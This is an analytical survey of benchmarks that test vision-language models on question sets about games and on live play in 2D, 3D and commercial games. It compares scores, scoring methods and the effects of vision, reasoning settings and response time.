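The scores below are averages over four categories of game. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

| | 20 games also used for training | Ten held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.75% | 81.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.95% | 67.60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.69% | 50.34% |
| GPT-4o | 40.52% | 43.81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.78% | 27.09% |
| Random guessing | 11.90% | 9.68% |

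The human participants were science and engineering undergraduates who didn't know the games. They answered 623 questions, about 20 per game, on slides they could draw on. They scored 84.75% on the first 20 games, with a standard error of just under two points based on roughly 415 questions, so their 26-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is much larger than sampling error. The lead shrank to 14 points on the held-out games. In one category there, pattern recognition, Gemini scored 77.4% and people 73.8%, but the human score is probably based on only about 50 answers.

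Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on 3D spatial games, with 46.9% against 85.2% for people on the first 20 games. In one example, GPT-4o was asked to count the cubes in a solid block. It judged every edge to be five cubes long and answered 125, but the block measured four by four by three, so the correct answer was 48.

The 2026 version of the paper still tests these older models, so the best evidence on newer ones comes from similar sets. For *Game2Real-Bench*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 questions from 18 small games and had a program check every answer. Their published figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol got about 74% of the game questions right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 59% and Claude Opus 4.8 55%. Gemini's predecessor also scored 59% on GameQA, but Gemini may still have improved, because the games are different and 600 of the 1,000 questions have no options to choose from.

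Liu and colleagues also tested the models on 400 questions about real images and video. Across 25 models, these scores had a correlation of 0.935 with the scores on the games. A correlation this high is unsurprising because the models range from ones with two billion parameters to the leading commercial systems, and almost any two tests would rank such different models similarly. The results match less closely among the top models. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 15 points on the games but trailed it by about two on the real images and video.

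GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.8% on all 1,400 questions when it could reason at length before answering, and 28.3% when it couldn't. That difference of about 41 points is four times the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the reasoning setting.

OpenAI's models have improved on the multiple-choice gameplay questions of *GameHorizon Suite* (2026), from 62.8% accuracy for GPT-5.2 to 74.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A similar rise on GameQA would close much of the gap between the models and the undergraduates.

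### VCBench: generated videos

*VCBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses code to generate video instead of still pictures. Its Python programs render ten kinds of scene, most of them modeled on simple games, in clips of 8, 24 or 60 seconds. In *Sky Battle*, a plane at the bottom of the screen shoots at enemy planes, and one question asks how many of them the player destroyed. The program logs events as it renders the clip, and the answer comes from that log. GPT-4 drafted the question templates and people filtered them. The benchmark has 800 videos and 3,270 multiple-choice questions, without worked solutions.

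A GameQA state-prediction question gives the model one picture and asks what would happen next, whereas a VCBench question usually asks what happened in a clip the model has to watch. VCBench is therefore closer to the human-written questions about glitches and gunfights, but its answer key needed no human labeling.

The programs also control the difficulty through settings such as the number and speed of the enemies. Qwen2-VL-72B, the best model in the original paper, scored 63.3% on easy videos, 50.1% on medium ones and 44.4% on difficult ones. Guessing would give about 32%. Li and colleagues highlight *Sky Battle*, where the same model fell from 40.0% to 33.3% and then 23.3%. These scores are all multiples of 1/30, so each level of that scene apparently has only 30 questions, which gives a standard error of eight or nine points. The drop across all ten scenes is much better evidence because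 it is based on about a thousand questions per level.

A later version of the paper, renamed *VideoCogQA*, also used the log for another experiment. For 200 questions, it replaced the video with a written description of everything in the log, and scores for GPT-4 and a large Qwen model rose substantially. Li and colleagues conclude that the models could reason about the events but had trouble getting them from the video. They are probably right, but the description lists every event, while a model that samples frames from a video may never receive some of them. In a separate test that supports their conclusion, they showed two models single frames of colored shapes in a grid and asked them to describe each cell. Both models often got the shapes' sizes wrong.

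Few human-written sets allow this test, because there is no complete record of what happens in a Reddit clip. With a generated set, it takes almost no effort. The test separates seeing from reasoning without reading the model's steps, and it would work just as well for GameQA's boards.

### More questions, or more kinds of question

Tong and colleagues say that a finished data engine can produce unlimited samples. For example, a Sokoban room of three by three squares has 504 ways to place a player, a box and a target on different squares ($9 \times 8 \times 7$), and there are 256 possible lists of four moves ($4^4$). A single template that asks where the player ends up therefore gives 129,024 different questions, slightly more than GameQA's entire training set. But the target doesn't affect where the player ends up, so only 18,432 of these questions differ in a way that could change the answer,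 and they all test the same skill.

The generated questions are new instances of a known template. A new kind of question, or a new game, needs a new template and new code. Tong and colleagues wrote a prompt for a language model to suggest three to five new templates of each type, but people still review the suggestions and choose among them. Tong and colleagues expect better coding models to reduce the 7.5 hours of work per game, which seems likely, but that work produces only about five tasks. A dataset can therefore be "scalable", meaning that more data needs no human annotation, and still provide only new instances of existing templates. Li and colleagues use the word for VCBench, whose programs can render endless videos, but only of the same ten kinds of scene.

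Testers can reliably check whether a model has memorized the public questions and answers by running the program again and comparing the model's scores on the old and new batches. Liu and colleagues guarded against memorization from the start by generating their test questions separately from their 23,893 training questions, with different random seeds and layouts, and removing any that overlapped.

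Testing on a new batch of questions doesn't show whether a model has practiced the templates. All 102 tasks in GameQA's training set also appear in its test set, with new boards. When Tong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked solutions, it gained about 23 points on new questions from the same 20 games and only about two on held-out games. Anyone can do the same with a public question generator, without seeing a test item. The model would really have learned those tasks, but its score would no longer be much evidence of its ability on games it hadn't practiced.

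## Live play in puzzle, grid and other two-dimensional games

A program that generates questions about a board can also let a model play on it. Two-dimensional games suit live play because they run quickly on ordinary computers and a single screenshot often shows everything the model needs to see.

*ING-VP* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses six short puzzles with simple rules. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) combines six existing games, ranging from errands in a small grid world to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. *V-MAGE* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses arcade-style games in which objects move smoothly across the screen instead of jumping from square to square.

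| Benchmark | Games | What the model sees | What it returns | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ING-VP | Sokoban, maze, Sudoku, eight queens, Tower of Hanoi, 15-puzzle | A picture of the board, or the board as text | One move, or a whole solution | Share of levels solved |
| BALROG | BabyAI, Crafter, TextWorld, Baba Is AI, MiniHack, NetHack | A text description, with or without a picture | One action per turn | Progress from 0 to 100 |
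| V-MAGE | Flappy Bird, Race, Super Mario, Pong, Tempest Run | The latest screenshots, usually three | One action per turn | Elo rating |

### A whole solution or one move at a time

ING-VP has 300 levels, 50 for each of its six puzzles. The solutions are short, with at most eight moves in the Sokoban, maze and sliding-tile levels and only ten empty cells in the Sudoku grids. The eight-queens puzzle, where no queen may attack another, starts with one queen already on the board, in a different place each time, so that a model can't just recite a memorized solution.

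Zhang, Guo and colleagues ran every level in several ways. In the one-step version, the model sees the starting board and writes out the entire solution. In the multi-step version, it gives one move, the game carries it out, and the model sees the new board. Both versions exist with a picture and with the board typed out as text. These are the shares of levels that four of the models solved:

| Model | Picture, whole solution | Picture, move by move | Text, whole solution | Text, move by move |
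|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.0% | 0.3% | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 3.3% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.7% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| InternVL2-Llama3-76B | 3.0% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

Given pictures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 21 of 300 levels when it wrote the whole solution at once and one when it moved step by step. GPT-4o solved one level with a whole solution and ten step by step. Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that breaking a puzzle into steps doesn't help and can hurt, but their table supports this only for some models. Of the 13 models that took pictures, seven did worse step by step and six did better, mostly by a handful of levels.

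Claude collapsed because it tended to repeat an invalid move until it ran out of attempts, a weakness that a fixed question set can't reveal. An invalid move left the board unchanged, so the next picture was the same. GPT-4o varied its answers more and sometimes got past the obstacle.

Moving step by step may also be harder because the model has to read a new picture before every move, while giving a whole solution requires reading only one. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tried two separate ways to improve the step-by-step version, taking the most common of ten answers at each step and making the model write a full plan before it moved. In the example they give, neither made it perform as well as the one-step version. Giving models a record of their earlier answers didn't help either, and an undo option didn't help in Sokoban, Sudoku and eight queens. The models often reached positions they could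 only escape by undoing a move, but almost none of them did.

Most models solved more levels from text than from pictures, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues take as a sign that vision is a bottleneck. Their error analysis makes this less certain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They sorted all 555 of its failed one-step attempts into two kinds. If the first instructions were invalid, they counted a failure to understand the board, and if the solution went wrong later, they counted a planning error. Failures to understand the board made up about 58% of the total with both pictures and text. Claude apparently found a grid of typed characters about as hard to read as a picture.

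### Fifty decisions in a row

A model that reads each board fairly well may still fail at long games, because small error rates compound. If a game takes $n$ decisions, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p^n$.

| Accuracy per decision | 8 decisions | 50 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 8% | almost 0% |
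| 99% | 92% | 61% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 37% |

By this calculation, an increase from 95% to 99% that looks minor on a question set makes a large difference in a game of 50 moves. But people do finish games like NetHack, which can take tens of thousands of actions. The calculation implies that this is impossible, so its assumptions must be wrong for many games.

The main reason is that players can often correct a mistake. Suppose a player stands 50 steps from the exit of a maze, and each move takes it one step closer with probability 95% and one step farther away otherwise. With exactly 50 moves allowed, it gets out 8% of the time. Each mistake uses up two moves, including the one needed to undo it, so with 60 moves allowed the player can make five mistakes and still get out. This raises its success rate to about 92%. Raising its accuracy to 99% while keeping the 50-move limit would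 help less.

The move budget greatly affects scores. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 138 live environments, including several BALROG games, in *System1-Arena*. They made a task harder if random play succeeded at least 20% of the time or models generally succeeded at least 90% of the time. In BabyAI, Baba Is AI and the MiniHack mazes, they did so by cutting the budget to twice the length of the shortest solution.

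Other features of live play make success less likely than the formula predicts. A model can have a high average accuracy and still fail every game because of one hard decision. If it gets 49 easy moves right and always fails at the fiftieth, its accuracy is 98% and the formula gives it a 36% chance of success, but its real chance is zero. In Sokoban, that move could be a single push that must go left rather than down.

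Reversible moves can also cause problems, because they let a model go in circles. In the 15-puzzle, the player can always undo a move by sliding the tile back. Gemini 1.5 Pro made moves that changed the board 76.5% of the time but solved only 0.7% of the levels. Paglieri and colleagues saw something similar in TextWorld, a text-only game, where models looking for a coin kept returning to rooms they had already searched. Claude's repeated invalid moves show that a model may also fail to use the feedback it gets.

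Chen and colleagues also tested single decisions by showing models recorded moments from other agents' attempts and asking, for example, which action to take or whether a step was correct. Three models tied at 67.8%. At that rate, ten independent decisions would all be right about 2% of the time. In the live environments, the best model, Gemma-4-31B, succeeded 32.9% of the time, while four small models built for quick decisions never exceeded 3.1%. The two sets of figures cover different tasks, so they can't confirm or refute the formula, but they do show that accuracy on single steps is poor evidence of success over a whole episode.

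### Adding a picture to a description

BALROG's games differ mostly in length. In BabyAI, the player follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball", which takes about ten turns. Crafter is a survival game in the style of *Minecraft*, with 22 achievements and about 1,000 turns. In Baba Is AI, the player changes the rules by pushing blocks with words on them. MiniHack consists of small tasks built on the NetHack engine, including mazes and Boxoban, a kind of Sokoban. NetHack takes 10,000 to 100,000 turns, and the game ends if the character dies.

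Each turn, the model gets a text description of the scene, such as "a wall 5 steps ahead", and a record of the last 16 observations. It then chooses an action from a list. If its reply isn't a valid action, the software reports the error to the model and carries out a default action, such as doing nothing. BabyAI, Baba Is AI and MiniHack score each attempt 0 or 100. The other games give partial credit, which in Crafter is the share of achievements reached.

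In the version with pictures, the model gets an image of the current scene in addition to the text. ING-VP replaces the picture with text, but BALROG keeps the text in both versions, so the picture mostly repeats what the model has already been told. These are the average scores from November 2024:

| Model | Text only | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 22.6 |
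| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6 | 14.9 |

The columns are not quite comparable. TextWorld has no pictures, so the second column apparently averages five games and the first averages six. This affects the Gemini models, which scored zero in TextWorld because Google's safety filter wrongly flagged the prompts. Without TextWorld, Gemini 1.5 Pro's text score would be 25.2 ($21.0 \times 6/5$), almost the same as its score with pictures. Gemini 1.5 Flash's text score would be 17.6, so its score of 14.9 with pictures would be a small loss instead of a tiny gain.

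GPT-4o's loss is real, because the missing game, TextWorld, cannot explain all of it. That would require a TextWorld score of about 81, which is incompatible with an overall average of 32. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain of 2.8 points is about one standard error, though it could be larger if TextWorld were included.

Paglieri and colleagues suggest that adding pictures can make a model play worse because VLMs learn mostly from natural photographs with captions, so small grid pictures are unfamiliar and training favors describing a scene over acting in it. They think Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better partly because Anthropic had trained it to operate computers, which requires acting on what is on the screen. They tested neither idea. The test's design may also contribute, because a model that misreads the picture has two conflicting accounts of the same scene and must choose between them. A drop in this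 test therefore shows that pictures can distract a model, but doesn't measure how well the model sees.

BALROG also includes a small comparison between answering questions and playing. Models often left NetHack's dungeon soon after starting, which ends the game, and GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food. When asked in a separate conversation, the models correctly said that both actions were dangerous, a mismatch that Paglieri and colleagues call the "knowing-doing gap". On a question set about NetHack, the models would have received credit for knowledge that they didn't use in play.

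### Which early failures newer models have overtaken

In 2024, the best NetHack score was 1.57%, by OpenAI's o1-preview. Scores on MiniHack were close to zero, and no model solved a single Boxoban puzzle or quest. BALROG has a public leaderboard, and Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMem*, list later scores from it:

| Model | Crafter | MiniHack | NetHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 17.5 | 1.7 |
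| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49.5 | 27.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Thinking | 55.0 | 27.5 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 40.0 | 6.8 |

Models can now complete some MiniHack tasks. Gemini 3 Pro scored 40%, which corresponds to 16 successes in 40 attempts across eight tasks. The average doesn't show whether any of the 16 successes were on Boxoban puzzles, so models may still fail those puzzles.

NetHack scores have risen further since then. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, report that GPT-6 Astra now has the best single game on the leaderboard, at 20.6%. They built an agent that runs GPT-5.6 in a coding tool, logs everything that happens, and searches the log with code. Its best first game reached 25.7%. When it kept its log across five games in a row, its best game reached 40.8%.

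These scores come from the best of several games, and averages are lower. Over ten series of five games, the best game in each series averaged 24.5%. BALROG takes the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level that the player reached, and looks up how often human games that got this far ended in a win. A score of 25.7% means that about a quarter of them did. An agent that got there with poor equipment or little health could have a much smaller chance of winning. Even so, scores clearly improved between 2024, when the best was 1.57%, and 2026, when it was 25.7%.

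Progress with pictures is harder to judge. Fox and colleagues gave their agent text, and Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, which republishes the leaderboard, also describes the observations as text. The high scores show that models have become much better at long games, but not whether a picture still makes some models play worse.

### A new dungeon for every game

BALROG shows why Tong and colleagues are misleading when they mark live environments "N/A" under "scalable". NetHack, one of the games in BALROG, builds each dungeon from a random seed, a number that determines the layout, monsters and items. Another playthrough needs only a new seed and no labelling, because the game itself tracks how far the player gets.

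The entry is wrong if "scalable" describes what an evaluator can do, but defensible if the word describes a stored data set, since an environment has no stored items to count.

Programs generated most of the levels in ING-VP, and search algorithms kept the solutions within eight moves. This kind of check is necessary because a randomly placed Sokoban box may be impossible to move to its target. But the published set is still fixed, with the same 50 levels per puzzle for every model, and a model could memorize them as easily as a list of questions.

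BALROG can become fixed in practice too. Wu and colleagues used ten seeds, numbered 42 to 51, and their method for improving an agent kept a change only if it raised the average score on those same seeds. Using the same dungeons for both versions makes the comparison fairer, because neither gets an easier one, but repeated testing on a few known worlds gradually turns them into practice material.

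Fox and colleagues' results need similar caution because each series of five games used one seed, so some of the rise from 25.7% to 40.8% could come from the agent learning about that particular dungeon. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having models play ten new games of NetHack in each of 40 rounds, while letting them revise their own notes and tools. Claude Opus 5.5's average in-game score rose from about 2,000 points to about 6,000, a gain that a memorized map couldn't have produced. The other models gained little or got worse, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from about 570 points to 420.

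New dungeons also make scores noisier, because some are harder than others. Gemini 3 Pro's 6.8% on NetHack is an average over five games, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 50 games, each thousands of turns long.

Like GameQA's templates, procedural generation (the automatic building of levels) can produce endless examples, but the rules never change. It stops a model from memorizing a map, but not from learning strategy guides for a game that people have discussed online for decades.

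### Movement off the grid

Sokoban and most of BALROG's games take place on a grid, so a few coordinates describe a position exactly. Zheng and colleagues argue that such games test vision weakly, because a model can turn the picture into text once and then work from the text alone. They chose games with continuous movement, where a bird or a ball can be anywhere on the screen. The model gets only screenshots and the rules, with no description of the scene.

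In Pong, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, so a model has to predict where the ball will arrive. It needs at least two frames to do this, because one frame does not show which way the ball is going. If the ball is at (10, 20) in one frame and (14, 23) in the next, it moves 4 units across and 3 up per frame. With the paddle at 40 on the horizontal axis, the ball needs 6.5 more frames to cover the remaining 26 units, and it arrives at a height of $23 + 6.5 \times 3 = 42.5$. If the model misreads the first height as 19, it calculates a climb of 4 per frame and expects the ball at 49, which is off by 6.5 units. On a grid, a model that is off by less than half a square still names the right square.

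Most models clearly beat random play in tests of locating objects in a single frame, but almost none did in tests of tracking objects across several frames. When Zheng and colleagues added a text description of the game state to two levels, one from Pong and one from Flappy Bird, most models improved a lot. In most cases they still played worse than people, so poor vision explains only part of the gap.

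Some models also stopped reacting to what they saw. In Flappy Bird, Qwen2.5-VL-72B changed its reasoning once every 19.3 turns, while GPT-4o changed it every 1.6 turns. Zheng and colleagues call this anchoring bias and report that models which changed their answers less often had lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.75. With only five models, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.88 to be statistically significant, so the link is plausible but weakly supported. This behavior resembles Claude's repeated moves in ING-VP.

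Response time is a further difficulty in games with movement, because play normally continues while a model reasons. Chen and colleagues run Atari games and several other environments in a real-time mode. The game moves forward by each model's measured response time, repeating the model's last action meanwhile, so a slow model acts on an outdated image.

### What an Elo rating measures

A score of 80 may be excellent in one V-MAGE game and ordinary in another, so averaging the raw scores would make little sense. Zheng and colleagues use Elo ratings instead, which come from chess. They pair models at random on each level and compare their scores there and their rates of valid actions to decide who won, though the two never actually play each other. In the standard version of the method, if model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has $R_B$, A's expected result is

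$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the match, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ controls the size of the change. Beating a stronger model therefore raises A's rating more than beating a weaker one. Match order affects the final ratings, so Zheng and colleagues repeat the calculation for 10,000 random orders and combine the results.

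GPT-4o had the highest average rating, 1550, just ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-72B with 1545. A program that chose its moves at random got 1451, so by the rating formula GPT-4o would beat it in only about 64% of matches. In Pong, the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, would beat random play about 54% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL finished slightly below random play overall.

Elo ratings rank models against each other, but they ignore the margin of victory and don't show whether the top model plays well. Comparing models with people is more useful for that. In the first level of Race, where the player steers a car to a trophy, InternVL2.5-78B scored 99.99 and the five human players averaged 100. In the fourth level, which depends on how things change over time, people still scored 100, while the best model, GPT-4o, scored 22.92. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones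 would probably do better.

### Games with other players

In all of these games except Pong, the model mainly has to deal with the game itself. With other players, the next state also depends on their actions, so the same move can be good against one opponent and bad against another. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 VLMs on ten multiplayer games, including cooperative games, competitive games and games in which the players' interests partly overlap.

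One benchmark uses questions as well as live play. For each game, 400 questions test whether the model recognizes what is on the screen, and another 400 ask what another player will do next. The model then plays the game and is scored on a scale where random play gets 0 and a reference player regarded as optimal gets 100. The best models reached 84.9% on recognition, 46.6% on prediction and 31.4 in play. Random guessing gets 23.0% on the prediction questions across all games. o3 had the highest overall prediction score, but in Pong it predicted the next action only 25.8% of the time, which is worse than random guessing for that game.

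Scores also depend on the other players. Xu and colleagues let models play against copies of themselves or against conventional game programs. In some games where the players' interests partly conflict, open models scored about as well as commercial reasoning models because they acted in ways that benefited both sides. The same behavior could lower their scores against an opponent that exploits it.

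## Live play in three-dimensional and commercial games

A Sokoban screenshot shows the whole room from above, including the character, and every square is the same size. In a 3D game, the camera is inside the world, so the player has to work out how far away things are, what lies outside the picture and where the character is standing, often by moving.

### What a third dimension adds

An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears about $w = fW/Z$ pixels wide on the screen, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 500 pixels, a one-meter door five meters away is 100 pixels wide, and so is a two-meter gate ten meters away. A model given a single picture can't tell which is farther unless it knows how large such things usually are. A model playing the game can step to the side and compare the two views. After a step of one meter, the door has shifted by 100 pixels and the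 gate by only 50, so the gate is twice as far away.

In *PokeGym* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark set in the open-world game *Pokémon Legends: Z-A*, a target may be off the screen, partly hidden, or recognizable only from certain angles, so the player has to turn the camera and search.

The player's position is also harder to find. On the Sokoban board a model can read it off as (1,3), but in a first-person game the character isn't in the picture. The model has to recognize landmarks or add up its moves, and small errors in the moves build up. According to one prompt for the shooter *Doom II*, a quarter turn takes 14 presses of an arrow key, or about 6.4 degrees per press. A model that presses 12 times turns only 77 degrees. If it then walks 20 meters, it ends up about 4.5 meters from where it meant to go.

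GameQA's *3D Reconstruction* puzzles, which use still pictures of stacked cubes, test a small part of what live three-dimensional play requires. The model has to judge depth from a flat picture in which some cubes cover others. It doesn't have to turn a camera or keep track of its position, and the picture has to contain enough information to determine the answer.

In the comparison table by Tong and colleagues, GameQA and VideoGameBench both get a tick for 3D scenes. Only four of VideoGameBench's 20 publicly named games are 3D: *Quake*, *Doom*, *Doom II* and *The Need for Speed*. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.9% on GameQA's 3D spatial games and 0% on both of the 3D games that VideoGameBench names in its test set. The two scales are too different for the gap to measure how much harder playing is than answering questions, but a reader who saw only the ticks would expect the benchmarks to test much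 the same thing.

### VideoGameBench and its first checkpoint

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests seven models on popular 1990s games, run on emulators, which are programs that imitate old consoles and computers. It has 13 games for development and 10 for testing, so published tables list it with either 23 games or 10. The model gets the raw game screen, a description of the goal and the controls, and its own notes. The rules forbid maps drawn over the screen and any data from the game's memory.

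The scoring works without access to the game's variables:

1. The researchers take a complete walkthrough video from YouTube and pick frames that every player must see, such as the screen after a certain boss fight.
2. A program turns each frame into a short string of bits, called a perceptual hash, that comes out nearly the same for similar-looking pictures.
3. During play, the program hashes every frame the game produces. If the result differs from a stored one in fewer than 12 bits, the model has normally reached that checkpoint.
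4. The score is the point in the video where the furthest checkpoint appears, as a percentage of the video's length.

In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shared the best overall score, 0.48%. Both reached only one checkpoint across the ten games, the first in *Kirby's Dream Land*, which comes 4.81% of the way through the walkthrough. Averaged over ten games, that gives 0.48%. GPT-4o scored 0.09% for obtaining its first Pokémon in *Pokémon Crystal*, and the other four models scored zero, so every point came from a 2D game.

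Models that score zero can have made quite different amounts of progress. In *Doom II*, finishing the first level earns 0.81%. In *Civilization*, the only checkpoint is winning the game, so a model that built a large empire and then lost would score zero. Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues inspected the runs by hand and found that the models never got past the very beginning of a game.

The rules allow a run to last 20 times as long as the walkthrough, or about 226 hours for *Pokémon Crystal*, but many runs were short. To save money, the researchers stopped a run after a lost game, after 100 steps on an unchanged screen, or after spending about $30 without reaching a new checkpoint. No run of *The Need for Speed* cost more than 62 cents. They ran each model once per game, and five repeated runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on three games gave almost the same results.

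Three of the ten test games are secret and run on a private server. They are meant to detect systems tuned to the public games, which should do worse on games their designers have never seen. In 2025 this comparison was uninformative because every model scored zero on the secret games and close to zero on the public ones.

The rule against hints is loosely applied in practice. The *Doom II* prompt includes advice on what enemies and doors look like, how to get away from a wall and when to shoot. The *Pokémon Crystal* prompt places the player in Pallet Town, where a different Pokémon game begins. Neither detail probably changed scores this low, but a later team could raise its score by writing better prompts, without using a better model.

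### What pausing the game changed

Most VideoGameBench games keep running while the model computes its reply, but VideoGameBench Lite pauses them. The Lite test set has three games: *Doom II*, *Kirby's Dream Land* and *The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening*. The best score was 1.6%, more than three times the score on the full benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only reached the same checkpoint in *Kirby's Dream Land* as before, for 4.81% on that game, but the score was now averaged over three games instead of ten. GPT-4o reached the only new checkpoint, also in *Kirby's Dream Land*.

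Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues report that all the models played considerably better when the game paused, even where the score stayed at zero. But slow replies can't have been the main obstacle. In *Link's Awakening*, the models recognized the door at the bottom of the screen but kept pressing "down" wherever the character stood. In *Doom II*, Gemini 2.0 Flash used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead.

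Results from three practice games suggest that the models have trouble with basic control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro clicked on all ten targets in the first game, but no model dragged more than one of ten markers along a path. In simple mazes, they scored 80% and 50%, respectively. One of the researchers completed all three games with the same information and controls. The team also reached the first checkpoint of *Kirby's Dream Land* and of *Doom II* this way, so the interface does not make the games impossible. They did not measure how far an ordinary player would get.

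### Newer models on other games

Later benchmarks such as GameVerse, OmniGameArena and LiveCraft cite VideoGameBench but run newer models on other games, so the evidence of progress since May 2025 is indirect. Models from 2026 complete many short tasks in 3D games, but when they have only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse, they still fail most long ones.

*OmniGameArena* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve games built for the benchmark. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses *Minecraft*, where players gather materials, build tools and explore a world made of blocks. The table compares first attempts made without special tools.

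| Benchmark | Tasks | How it scores play | Best result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGameBench | 10 games | Matching frames with a walkthrough | 0.48% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | First checkpoint of two games |
| GameVerse | 15 games | The game's own score, or a model judge | 31 of 100 (ByteDance's Seed-1.8) | 69 for beginners, 97 for experts |
| PokeGym, later version | 114 tasks in one game | Game memory | 37.2% of attempts (GPT-5.4) | None in the main results |
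| OmniGameArena | 7 single-player games, 5 for two players | Progress in the game | 0.43 of 1 on single-player games (GPT-5.5) | None in the main results |
| LiveCraft-Lite | 29 tasks in one game | Game state | 17.0 of 100 (Claude Opus 5.5) | None in the main results |

The GameVerse and OmniGameArena averages are calculated from the published scores for each game. The percentages can't be compared across rows. A PokeGym task ends after a few hundred actions at most, while 100% on VideoGameBench means finishing ten whole games.

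For GameVerse, Zhang, Liu and colleagues recruited 37 people for 458 sessions of play. In *Genshin Impact*, a 3D fantasy game, all seven models scored 14.3, which is what one milestone out of seven would give. Beginners averaged 63.3. In the racing game *Forza Horizon 5*, the models scored between 2.4 and 5.4, while beginners scored 73.9. Without the beginners' scores, a reader couldn't tell whether the models were weak or the tasks unreasonable. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the benchmark's maze every time, so the difficulty isn't with playing games in general.

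### PokeGym: stuck against a wall

In PokeGym, the model receives only images of the game. A separate program reads the character's coordinates and the state of each quest from the emulator's memory. This allows scoring based on the game's state, even though this commercial game has no official way to read its variables. The program finds the values by searching for known byte patterns, so it works with only one version of the game.

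The first version of the benchmark had 30 tasks: ten quests, each with three levels of instruction. For a quest that involves a hotel, the fullest instructions describe the route and mention that the owner is behind the reception desk. The second level leaves out the desk, and the third gives only the goal of finding and talking to the owner. Comparing the levels should show whether a model has trouble seeing, following steps or planning.

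The results didn't follow that pattern. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 44.5% of attempts with the fullest instructions and 74.4% without the visual details. On navigation tasks, the rates were 20% and 70%, apparently 4 and 14 successes out of 20. Other models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, did better with the details. One guess is that the extra description sent Gemini toward the wrong objects.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues found that the models' biggest problem was getting stuck against obstacles, and that models that got stuck more often had lower success rates. Weaker models mostly kept walking without detecting that they were stuck. Stronger models identified the problem in their replies but still failed to get free. A strong model might therefore pass a question set that tests whether it recognizes a blocked path in a picture, even though it could not get free in the game.

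A later version of PokeGym has 114 tasks, five attempts at each and a different division into categories. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 37.2% of attempts, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 18.6%, after scoring about 60% on the two more detailed levels of the first version. Because the model was the same, the tasks or the setup must have become harder, so PokeGym scores need to be reported with the version they come from.

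### New games that no model has read about

Training data can include guides to well-known games, so Lin, Qian and colleagues built twelve new games in Unreal Engine 5, a standard tool for making 3D games. They then asked a Gemini model to identify games from screenshots. It recognized none of the new games, compared with four of the six in BALROG and all of those in two other benchmarks. It could still describe the rules of half of the new games from the screenshots alone. Some guessing of this kind is unavoidable, since game designers want players to grasp the rules quickly.

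Two of the games nearly isolate the effect of the third dimension. In both, the player runs an obstacle course and is scored on the share completed, but one game is a flat side view and the other is 3D. Eight of the ten VLMs got less far in 3D, and their average fell from 0.19 to 0.12. GPT-5.5 scored 0.47 in the flat game and 0.13 in 3D, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.08 and 0.20. The comparison suggests that 3D is harder, but it doesn't measure by how much, because the courses have different obstacles and each score averages only five attempts.

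GPT-5.5 had the best score in four of the seven single-player games, but Claude Opus 4.6 did best in a search for hidden triggers, scoring 0.84 against 0.60 for the next model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at shooting monsters. An average over games therefore depends heavily on which games the designers chose.

These scores come from paused play. In a second test, the researchers measured how long each model took to compute a reply and let the game run for that long before carrying out the action. The effects differed by game:

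- In the monster-shooting game, GPT-5.5 fell from 0.46 to 0.06, because targets had moved by the time it fired.
- In *SoloCraft*, where the player collects and delivers items before a deadline, it fell from 0.25 to 0.05. It completed only eight actions per game instead of 43, and each action earned about as much as before.
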